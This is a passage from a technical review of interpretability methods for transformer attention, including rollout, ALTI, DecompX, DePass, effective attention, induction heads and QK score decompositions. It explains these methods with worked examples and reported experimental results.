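Jin and colleagues' alternative scores each token by its best route. It adds up 1/weight along each route and takes the inverse of the smallest total, so one weak edge is enough to give a route a low score. These scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.52 to 0.68. Each measured effect is an average over two different replacements of the same token, whose effects correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that scores could still have reached correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 despite this noise.

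For the token that held the answer, the best route was a single jump in 94–100% of prompts. This suggests that the relays rollout was designed to find are rare in these tasks. In all nine datasets, the largest weight that the answer position gave a token in any one layer predicted the effects better than rollout did, even without tracing. However, Jin and colleagues didn't confirm the jumps by ablation, and only 34 of the prompts needed two steps. Questions about longer texts that require more than copying may well involve more relays.

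### Half for the residual stream

The factor of one half in A = 0.5W + 0.5I was chosen for convenience, not measured. It implies that, on average, information takes the attention edge in half of the layers, or 16 times in a model with 32 layers. The path that uses only the residual stream gets a weight of 1/2³², about one in four billion. A very important current token can therefore get almost no credit unless the heads also attend to it.

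Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the half with a share that they measured in each layer:

attention's share = (length after + length of attention output − length before) / (2 × length after)

"Before" and "after" refer to the residual stream on either side of the attention heads. If the attention output is a tenth as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, its share is about 5%.

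They compared the predicted influence profiles with profiles measured from gradients, in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The measured influence was often U-shaped, with early and recent tokens mattering more than those in the middle. With the fixed half, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.60, meaning that the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 60% of the text's length to match the measurement. This was hardly better than the 0.62 from leaving out the residual stream altogether. Using the measured shares reduced the distance to 0.09.

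All three versions used the same attention matrices, so comparing them isolates the effect of the residual share. But the profiles were averages over many texts (1,000 in the main experiment), and for some models the matrices contained no information about the words. The result therefore shows where influence falls on average and can't identify which word mattered in a given text.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved, under some technical assumptions, that with any fixed attention share above zero, rollout eventually gives all the credit to the first token as the number of layers grows without limit. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so a trace that reaches it stays there. Later tokens keep some credit only if attention's share shrinks quickly enough from layer to layer that the sum of the shares stays finite.

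Rollout loses information with depth even without a causal mask. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) treat rollout as a propagation operator, a matrix that redistributes attention among tokens, not as an explanation of the model's predictions. They used the Dobrushin coefficient to measure how much the rollout scores depend on the position where tracing starts. The coefficient is half the sum of absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows of the rollout matrix. It is 1 when two rows have no overlap and 0 when all rows are identical.

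The models were small transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy stayed about the same. In the 20-layer models, tracing attention back from any position therefore gives practically the same list of sources.

The fixed half probably causes most of this. If every head spread its attention evenly, the coefficient would halve with each layer and reach 1/2²⁰, or about 0.00000095, after 20 layers. The trained models came close to that value. Training did affect which measurements rollout rated highest, but rollout's ranking of all 72 had almost no correlation with a gradient-based ranking.

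### Averaging the heads

For long-range dependencies, averaging the heads may be the most harmful simplification. Suppose one of a layer's 32 heads gives "cellar", the answer, a weight of 0.9, and the other 31 give it 0. The average weight is 0.028, and the residual mix halves it to 0.014. If those 31 heads each give 0.6 to an attention sink, the sink's score after the same two steps is about 0.29. "Cellar" then scores about a twentieth as much as the sink.

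Averaging also creates routes the model can't use. If one head moves information to position 2,500 and a different head reads from that position, rollout connects the two heads even when the second head's value matrix discards everything the first head wrote. Abnar and Zuidema note that both methods work on individual heads, but they averaged for simplicity. Some later methods learn how much weight each head should get.

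### Following the vectors

Vector-based methods follow the written vectors o(t,j) rather than the attention weights alone. They all fix these weights at their values from one run, even though other weights can sometimes produce the same output. They differ in how many of the model's other parts they include.

The simplest of these methods, the length correction from *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, scores a position by the length of its weighted vector. In BERT, the token that separates two passages gets a lot of attention, but it contributes little because its vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger (rank correlation −0.69). BERT also seems to limit the influence of common words through the length of their vectors. Vector length has a rank correlation of 0.75 with how rare a word is, compared with 0.06 for attention weights.

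With the weights fixed, the vectors add up exactly to the head's output, apart from any constant bias, but their lengths don't add up to the output's length because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. The correction gives every head its own scores. However, it covers only one layer, so it can't trace information back to the input.

#### ALTI

The removal tests on BERT were part of the evaluation of ALTI, a method by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà that measures the mixing in each layer before combining layers. ALTI accounts for the heads, the residual stream and the normalisation step. With the normalisation factor fixed at its observed value, the output at each position is an exact sum of one vector per attended position, plus constant terms. The vector for the current position includes what the residual stream carried over, so ALTI computes the residual share from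 the model itself.

ALTI then scores each vector by how close it lies to the output:

score of j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T(j)‖), divided by the sum of this quantity over all positions

Here y is the output, T(j) is the vector from position j, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector that points away from the output scores zero.

The decomposition is exact only up to this step. To combine layers, ALTI multiplies the score matrices, as rollout does, which discards the directions of the vectors. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks. Because it adds the heads together before scoring, it can't attribute credit to individual heads.

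Even with these shortcuts, ALTI did far better than rollout. Deleting the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered BERT's probability for its original answer by 0.372 on subject-verb agreement, compared with 0.108 for rollout. On Yelp reviews, which are longer, the drops were 0.255 and 0.076.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) combines ALTI with direct logit attribution for causal models such as GPT-2. In the paper's example, two positions in one layer add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". According to ALTI, the input word "upon" makes up half of the first position's content and a quarter of the second's, so "upon" contributes 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6 of the 14.

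One can calculate the 10 and the 4 separately for each head, which restores per-head credit for the final write to the logits. The heads that moved "upon" to those two positions still get no credit. The method was better than a version that ignores mixing at identifying relevant words far from the prediction, although these words were still in the same sentence.

#### DecompX and DePass

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits the vector at every position into shares, one for each input token, and carries the shares through all the layers instead of multiplying scores. At the start, each position has only its own token's share. A head then moves shares between positions using the observed attention weights, and the normalisation step rescales them by the observed factor. After the last layer, the shares add up exactly to the model's output scores.

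The feed-forward networks are the hard part because their neurons are nonlinear, which means a neuron's response to a sum of inputs generally isn't the sum of its responses to each one. DecompX replaces each neuron's response curve with a straight line through zero and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output. The line gives the correct output for the total input, so the shares still add up to that output.

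*DePass* (2025) carries shares through the model in much the same way as DecompX, but it fixes each neuron's output at the observed value and divides it among the shares with a softmax. This can give different results. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If it receives 3 from "cellar" and −1 from "key", it outputs 2. DecompX assigns 3 to "cellar" and −1 to "key", while DePass assigns 1.96 and 0.04. Both pairs add up to 2, but only DecompX's negative share shows that "key" reduced the output.

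Attributions that sum exactly to the output can also mispredict the effect of removing a token. If "key" had contributed −4, the neuron would output zero and both methods would assign zero to each word, even though removing "key" would raise the output to 3.

Of the two methods, only DePass can credit individual heads. DecompX labels shares by input token and adds the heads together. DePass can, for example, define one share for the output of each head in a layer and one for everything else. It then carries a head's output through the later layers, so the head also gets credit for indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses. The DePass paper runs the token and head versions separately, so a single run doesn't show which head moved which token's information. To credit a specific chain of heads, researchers decompose the paths between those heads.

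Both methods did well in removal tests. Modarressi and colleagues hid varying proportions of the words each method ranked most important from a BERT sentiment classifier. Average accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX's rankings and 57.7% with ALTI's. Even a version of DecompX without feed-forward networks or biases outperformed GlobEnc, which measures vector lengths in each layer and combines them by rollout. This suggests that carrying the vectors through the layers helps even without those components.

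DePass beat rollout and several gradient methods at finding the tokens whose removal most reduced Llama-2-13B's confidence in the right answer. With only the top-ranked tokens as input, the methods performed about equally well. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the heads that DePass ranked highest lowered accuracy more than zeroing heads chosen by the size of their output or by a gradient estimate.

The prompts in these DePass tests were a sentence or two long, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and DecompX was tested only on English text classification. These results provide little evidence about dependencies across thousands of tokens, where keeping the shares separate becomes a problem. With 5,000 input tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, one layer needs about 50 billion numbers, even after leaving out the shares that the causal mask makes zero. Grouping the tokens into sentences or paragraphs would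 reduce this number but make the credit less precise.

Fixing the attention weights also leaves out any influence a token has on where heads attend. When the story about Mara reaches "The spare key is still in the", the recent word "key" may lead a head to attend to "cellar". DecompX and DePass would credit "cellar" for the content the head copied, but give "key" no credit for directing the head to it.

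## Different attention weights that give the same output

Rollout, ALTI, DecompX and DePass all take a head's attention weights as given. But a head can often produce exactly the same output with very different weights. An attention map that seems to show a long-range dependency may therefore be one of many that would have had the same effect on the rest of the model.

Suppose value vectors have only one entry and a head can attend to three tokens. The token 4,000 positions back has the value 1, the token 10 back has the value 2, and the current token has the value 3. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) give an output of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and weights of (0, 1, 0) also give 2. Later layers therefore receive the same number in both cases, although the mean attention distance is 2,000 tokens in the first and 10 in the second.

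The contributions of individual positions are just as ambiguous. They are 0.5, 0 and 1.5 with the first set of weights, and 0, 2 and 0 with the second. A score based on the head's total output would be the same in both cases.

### Counting the alternatives

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, once the text is long enough, different attention weights can give the same output in any head. Let n be the number of positions the head can attend to and d_v the number of entries in a value vector. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the n vectors W_O v(j), and let a be the row vector of attention weights. The head's output is aT. Adding c to the weights leaves the output the same if cT = 0, and the vectors c with this property form the null space of T.

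All n rows of T come from value vectors with d_v entries, so at most d_v of the rows can be linearly independent. The dimension of the null space is n minus the number of independent rows:

dimension of the null space ≥ n − d_v

The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of c must sum to 0. This extra equation removes at most one more dimension:

dimension when the weights must sum to 1 ≥ n − d_v − 1

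In the example, 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so there is one free direction, (1, −2, 1). Adding half of it to the weights (0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0, 0.5).

Weights can't be negative either, but softmax makes every weight positive, so the weights can move in any free direction until one of them reaches zero. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its weights can therefore change only a little, unless a weighted average of other tokens' vectors is close to that token's vector. The ambiguity is worst for heads that spread their attention widely.

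Llama-3.1-8B has value vectors of 128 entries and accepts texts of up to 131,072 tokens. At the last position of such a text, the null space has at least 130,944 dimensions, or 130,943 when the weights must sum to 1. The output therefore determines at most 128 of the weights' 131,071 degrees of freedom, about 0.1%. At the 1,000th token, it determines at most 128 of 999. Before the 130th token, the bound doesn't guarantee that other weights would give the same output.

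Larger models don't reduce the problem. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) points out that most open model families add heads as they grow but keep the size of each head fixed. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) calculate that vectors would need about a million entries to keep every possible attention pattern over a million tokens distinguishable. They argue that models should attend to far fewer tokens instead. When they limited Qwen3.5-27B to attending to one token in 50 while generating text, its scores on retrieval, reasoning and coding tests stayed within 2 points of normal. This result doesn't follow from the theorem, since a head can lose most of the detail in its weights and still pass on the information the task requires. But the experiment suggests that most of the small weights make little difference.

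### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split a into a component inside the null space of T and a component at right angles to it, which they call effective attention:

effective attention = a − projection of a onto the null space of T

In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). It gives the correct output, since 1/7 + 4/7 + 9/7 = 2, but its weights sum to only 6/7. Effective weights can also be negative or greater than 1.

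Brunner and colleagues compared effective attention with raw attention in BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. The correlation between the two was exactly 1 up to 64 tokens and then fell as the texts got longer. The experiment covers only short texts, where the problem is mildest. At 128 tokens, the null space covers only about half of the dimensions, compared with over 99.9% at 131,072 tokens.

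In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at the separator token between passages. This peak disappears in effective attention. In one head, a link between the verb "make" and a pronoun 48 positions away stands out once the peak is gone. Brunner and colleagues warn against concluding much from this single case.

In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison on five language-understanding tasks, using a classifier to sort BERT's attention maps by their visual pattern. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to special tokens, dominated 27.9% of the maps with standard attention and 11.5% with effective attention. The separator token became less prominent in most tasks, but the special token that opens the text did not, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' example.

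Effective attention tends to suppress attention sinks because a token's effective weight for a given query is the dot product of its row in T with one fixed vector. A token that writes almost nothing therefore gets almost no weight. Effective attention also depends only on the output and the value vectors, so it can't show which of several equivalent sets of weights the head used. This limits what it can reveal about distance. If the head in the example attended only to the token 10 positions back, effective attention would still give the largest weight to the current token.

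### Could a trained head produce the alternatives?

A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues' proof leaves this step out. If keys have d_k entries, the matrix of scores for all pairs of positions has rank at most d_k, meaning that at most d_k of its rows are linearly independent. An alternative attention map is valid only if a score matrix within that rank limit can produce it.

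They tested this on a small transformer trained to classify film reviews, with keys of 64 entries. They took reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long and, for each one, built 1,000 alternative attention maps that gave the same head output. They then calculated the scores that would produce each map. Every score matrix had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of these maps.

However, the alternatives were random, and random matrices nearly always have the highest possible rank. The test shows that the model cannot produce typical alternatives, but it might be able to produce carefully chosen ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that attention weights are "more identifiable" than the earlier proof implied and can still be non-unique.

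For a single query, a simple count supports their position. If the text and its keys stay fixed, the query's 64 entries determine all the weights. Matching the output's 64 independent entries means solving 64 equations in 64 unknowns, which normally leaves no room for small changes to the query. Most of the alternatives in Brunner and colleagues' proof would therefore require different keys as well.

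Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using smaller keys, which restrict the possible weights further, or longer value vectors. With value vectors of 512 entries, the weights were unique up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy on ten text-classification datasets generally didn't drop. Both solutions are hard to apply to long texts. Guaranteeing unique weights over 131,072 tokens would require value vectors with at least 131,071 entries. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* cites a 2020 result that small queries and keys can prevent a head from forming the attention pattern it needs.

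### A version that sums to 1

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, wanted effective weights that people could still read as shares of attention. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights, so the remaining weights always sum to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, which would make them a probability distribution.

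That proof is wrong. With the values 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become roughly (0.818, 0.333, −0.152). The sum is still 1 and the output is still 1.03, but one weight is negative. In the original example, the method happens to give a valid distribution:

| Weights | 4,000 back (value 1) | 10 back (value 2) | Current token (value 3) | Output | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
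| First set | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Second set | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Effective attention, for either set | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2 | 670 |
| Efficient attention, for either set | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 1,337 |

Both methods replace two conflicting answers with one, but neither recovers the distance over which the head actually attended. The raw weights are still the right measure of how far a head attends.

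Naim and Asher experimented on simple classifiers with one attention layer. They used attention weights from an earlier dispute about whether attention explains predictions at all. Those weights were built to look different while giving nearly the same prediction, but their efficient attention was mostly similar.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the effect of deleting the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. Part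 of the mismatch therefore comes from the mixing of information between words before the attention layer, the same problem that rollout tries to solve in transformers.

They then changed the attention weights of trained models directly. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by at most 0.01, and found very different ones for many texts. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. Diabetes diagnoses were an exception, probably because a few words in the medical notes were decisive.

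The search shows that more than one set of attention weights can give the same prediction. The weights the model used may still have mattered, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternatives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made this their main objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They also noted that the average film review has 179 tokens while the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weights give the same result. By the count above, the weights can change in at least 177 independent directions without changing the output.

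In their own tests, they first checked whether the models needed attention. Making all the attention weights equal hardly changed performance on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets. They also retrained the models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On the diabetes data, the weights varied so much for patients without the diagnosis that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

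They then trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this required one attention layer to produce the alternative weights for every text. To test whether the weights were useful, they gave them to a simple model that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

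| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial weights were much less useful than the originals, except on the anemia data. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. But the adversarial models did exist, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. They argue that attention can still provide a plausible one.

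*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if removing the components identified as important lowers performance accordingly. Wiegreffe and Pinter use a simple model to test whether attention weights are informative, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. In the story about Mara, a large weight on "cellar" would be a plausible explanation of the answer, but not necessarily a faithful one.

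Later work showed that the result depends on training. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models whose real attention weights could mislead someone checking them. By contrast, *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that when models also had to predict masked words during training, adversaries generally had to depart further from the original predictions to attend differently.

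Dangal and Shakya studied the question in models that predict the next token. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head. The largest constant raised attention to these tokens by 16–24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, they changed for better and worse, with almost no net effect.

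They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, although they reported null results at 40 to 90. They ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds. They also changed all heads at once, so improvements in some heads could have cancelled out damage in others. The experiment is good evidence against using average attention as a measure of importance, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular head's weights matter.

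## Why a head attends where it does

DecompX and DePass take the attention weights as given, so they don't show why a head attended to "cellar". In a long text, this is often harder to explain than how the head copies the word, which only requires multiplying by the head's value and output weights. To pick the right word out of 5,000, the head needs a query and a key that match, and heads in earlier layers may have helped to build both.

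### A distant copy that needs two heads

Induction is the best-understood example. Suppose the story about Mara gives her surname once, with "Mara" at position 1,000 and "Quist" at position 1,001. When "Mara" appears again at position 5,000, the model predicts "Quist". A model doing induction predicts B after any sequence of the form A B … A, whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues described heads that do this in two-layer models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for them in 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

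A single head can't do this from the tokens alone. Its score for position 1,001 depends only on the residual stream at positions 5,000 and 1,001. In the first layer, the residual stream at 1,001 holds only "Quist", with no information that "Mara" came before it. The head could attend to the earlier "Mara" instead, but then it would copy "Mara".

Two heads in different layers can do it:

1. At position 1,001, a previous-token head attends one position back and writes "the previous token was Mara" to the residual stream. It does the same kind of thing at every other position.
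2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the residual stream, so its key at 1,001 now encodes "preceded by Mara".
3. At position 5,000, the induction head's query encodes "Mara". This matches the key at 1,001, which therefore gets a large attention weight.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Quist" from 1,001 and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output changes another head's keys. In their virtual attention heads, by contrast, one head passes content to the next through the values. The two hops here cover 1 token and 3,999 tokens. Sorting heads by mean distance would rank the previous-token head among the most local in the model, even though the long link depends on it.

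Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. At position 5,000, a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "Mara" and copies that token's position. The induction head's query then shifts the position forward by one and matches "Quist". The earlier head's output therefore feeds the induction head's query rather than its key, and both heads attend far back. This only works in models that add positions to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, and not in those that rotate queries and keys instead.

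A common word has many more earlier matches than a rare surname. When the story reaches "The spare key is still in the", the current token is "the", which has probably appeared hundreds of times. A head that matches only one preceding token couldn't distinguish "cellar" from the other words that followed "the". Many induction heads match several preceding tokens, and even "in the" would narrow the choice. Others match by meaning. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that completed repeated random sequences. When given the same sentence in three languages, it also attended to the word that came next in the earlier versions.

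Researchers usually detect induction heads with a prefix-matching score. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* computes it from a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice in a row. The score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its match in the first copy. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on phrases from the training data. But the token being scored is always 49 tokens back, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the head works at a distance of 3,999 tokens.

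### Ablation with frozen attention patterns

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model's ability to use context comes from induction heads. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In nearly all their models, the difference was about 0.4 nats after the early part of training, so the right token's probability is typically about 1.5 times higher at the 500th token.

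They then ablated heads one at a time in models with up to six layers. In the models without feed-forward networks, almost all of the improvement came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker in small models with feed-forward networks, where heads can also affect the output through neurons. They did not ablate heads in the larger models, and observed only that induction heads and the improvement appeared in the same short period of training. The texts were 512 tokens long and the ablated models were tiny, so these experiments are now mostly of historical interest.

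Oddly, ablating most of the other heads seemed to improve the use of context by this measure. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that only the context can predict and so makes the difference larger.

The published ablations are pattern-preserving, so the other heads keep their attention weights from a normal run. With these weights fixed, every head is linear. In a model without feed-forward networks, ablating a head therefore subtracts exactly the terms that pass through it, apart from the effects of normalisation.

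But freezing the attention weights also determines which head gets credit. In the Mara example, if the previous-token head is ablated in an otherwise normal run, the key at position 1,001 no longer encodes "preceded by Mara", and the induction head loses its target. With frozen attention weights, the induction head still attends to 1,001 and copies "Quist", so the previous-token head appears to contribute nothing to the copy. Ablating the induction head removes the copy under either method.

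Crediting the later head alone is a mistake, since it can't find "Quist" without the earlier one. Full ablation doesn't show how to divide the credit either. If nothing else compensates, switching off either head removes the whole benefit, so adding the two losses would count it twice.

Better evidence for the earlier head's role comes from a change to the architecture. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at every position with the key at the previous one:

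new key at j = s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. One-layer models normally never develop induction heads and gain little from context. With mixed keys, they improved with context, and models with two or more layers began to improve with context earlier in training. One-layer models apparently gain little from context because their keys normally lack information about the preceding token.

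Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested each step separately in two-layer models and described the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. When he replaced the previous-token head's attention with a rule that always attends one position back, he recovered 99% of the loss from ablating that head. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Allowing for longer matches added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained by exact matching, even in a very small model.

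### Splitting the score by singular vectors

To find out what made a head attend to a position, one can split the attention score itself. With q(t) = W_Q x(t) and k(j) = W_K x(j), the dot product of query and key depends on the two residual vectors and a single matrix, the product of W_Q transposed and W_K. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part has a strength σ_k, a direction u_k on the query side and a direction v_k on the key side:

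score(t,j) = sum over k of σ_k × (x(t) · u_k) × (v_k · x(j))

This leaves out the constant divisor and any biases. A term is large only if the residual stream has a large component along u_k at the query position and a large component along v_k at the key position. There are at most as many terms as entries in a key vector, which is 64 in GPT-2 small.

Here is an invented induction head at position 5,000, where the current token is "Mara". It compares "Quist" with "harbour", a noun elsewhere in the story:

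| What the term matches | σ | Query side | Key side, "Quist" | Key side, "harbour" | Term for "Quist" | Term for "harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara" with "preceded by Mara" | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| any token with any noun | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| nothing recognisable | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| total score | | | | | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The second term has the largest σ, but it adds 2.0 to the scores for both "Quist" and "harbour". Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so this term doesn't affect their relative weights. The first term accounts for the entire difference of 5 between the two scores, which gives "Quist" about 148 times the weight of "harbour".

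#### How many terms a head uses

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) applied this split to GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Anna and Tom were in the park, and Tom threw the ball to". The right answer was the other name, in this case "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand which heads do this, so Franco and Crovella could compare their results with a known circuit. They used 256 prompts of 14 to 20 tokens. They included a head only when it gave more than half its attention to one token, and they ignored attention to the first token.

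Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms were enough to account for a score, and often 2 or 3 were enough. Results were similar on 256 text excerpts unrelated to the task. The number of terms also fit what each head does. Head 11 in layer 4, a previous-token head, relied mainly on one term. Head 0 in layer 3, which detects repeated tokens, used many, presumably because it has to compare tokens along all their dimensions. An induction head also has to match arbitrary tokens, so it may also need many terms.

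These counts look more impressive than they are because of how Franco and Crovella counted. They kept the largest terms until their sum reached the full score and treated the rest as noise. If a head has seven terms of 3, 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2, the full score is 3, so the method keeps only the first term, even though the others are far from negligible.

The interventions are stronger evidence. For a given head, Franco and Crovella took the few directions that accounted for its attention score and looked for earlier heads whose output had a component along them. In almost every case they tested, removing only that component from an earlier head's output lowered the model's preference for the right name, and adding a second copy raised it. The edits typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain these effects.

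Restricting the search to these directions also made the earlier heads easier to find. When Franco and Crovella scored them by their whole contribution to a later head's score, many scored highly. When they counted only the selected directions, one head stood out, and Wang and colleagues had already found that it mattered. But the complete trace overlapped only partly with the known circuit. It contained 52% of the heads connected by the trace's most frequent links, and these made up 69% of the circuit's heads.

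#### Why singular vectors might be meaningful

The definition of singular vectors does not require them to correspond to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when they correspond to features. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that stands for a property of the text, such as "this is a name".

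In a toy model with 20 features, a head was trained to attend when one feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. The trained head had a single large singular value σ, and its singular vectors u and v pointed along the two features. The same happened in a larger model with 20 such pairs, where the pairs with the most effect on attention aligned first.

They also proved a theorem for the case of one pair. Let x₁ be the relevant feature on the query side and y₁ the one on the key side. If the target score is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, the trained matrix has exactly one term, with

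u ∝ C_X⁻¹ x₁ and v ∝ C_Y⁻¹ y₁

C_X is the matrix XXᵀ, where the columns of X are all the features that can occur on the query side, and C_Y is the equivalent for the key side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors align exactly with x₁ and y₁. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from x₁ and y₁. With features about as uneven as the most extreme estimate for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75, which is strong alignment but allows an angle of about 40 degrees.

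The toy model shows what happens if heads respond to pairs of features. Whether heads in real models do so is a separate question, and Franco and colleagues could test it only indirectly, by checking whether scores split into few terms. This time they split the score for the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens, which removes terms like the second one in the table above. They also used a better measure of sparsity:

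sparsity = (average size of the terms)² / average of the squared terms

This measure equals 1 when all n terms are the same size and 1/n when only one is nonzero. The seven terms in the earlier example score 0.82, which correctly indicates that they are not sparse.

In Pythia-160M, a small open model with published training checkpoints, the scores in the known name-completion circuit became much sparser during training. The effect disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept every σ the same, so a few large σ values alone can't explain the sparsity. By the older count, one to four terms were typically enough in Pythia, and most heads in GPT-2 also needed few. Some heads in the circuit remained much less sparse than others.

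*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the matrix into learned components instead of singular vectors, and studies the same previous-token head in layer 4 of GPT-2. Editing components weakened attention to the previous token at many positions. The more selective components mattered most for attention from "went" to the name "John" just before it, which suggests that the head responds partly to names. A single dominant singular vector may therefore make the head look more purely positional than it is.

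### Splitting the score by features

Kamath and colleagues, at Anthropic, split the score into pairs of features that people can label. They train a sparse autoencoder on each layer, a network that rewrites a residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. The residual stream at either position then becomes

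x = sum of z_i × f_i, plus a bias and an error

where f_i is a feature's direction and z_i its strength. Substituting this into the score for both positions gives one term for every pair of features:

term for features i and m = z_i(t) × z_m(j) × (W_Q f_i · W_K f_m)

Kamath and colleagues call the terms for the pairs QK attributions. Together with the terms that involve a bias or an error, they add up exactly to the score. A pair's term can be negative, which means the pair lowers the head's attention to that position.

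QK attributions explain where a head attends but not whether its attention had any effect. For that, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature at position j and a target feature at position t in the next layer:

head loading = z_s(j) × z_t(t) × [f_t · W_O W_V f_s] × a(t,j)

This resembles the direct logit contribution, but uses a feature's direction instead of the token's output direction. Links span only one layer because the number of chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. As a result, links through feed-forward networks are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

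#### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier tracing method, which froze the attention weights, showed that the prediction came from the first "Sally" but couldn't show why the model attended to that token.

The new method found both steps of induction. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the "Aunt" before it and turns "Aunt" into a feature for "the previous token was 'Aunt'". The largest terms in their attention scores pair "first name" features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side, so these heads, like the GPT-2 head, don't simply attend one position back.

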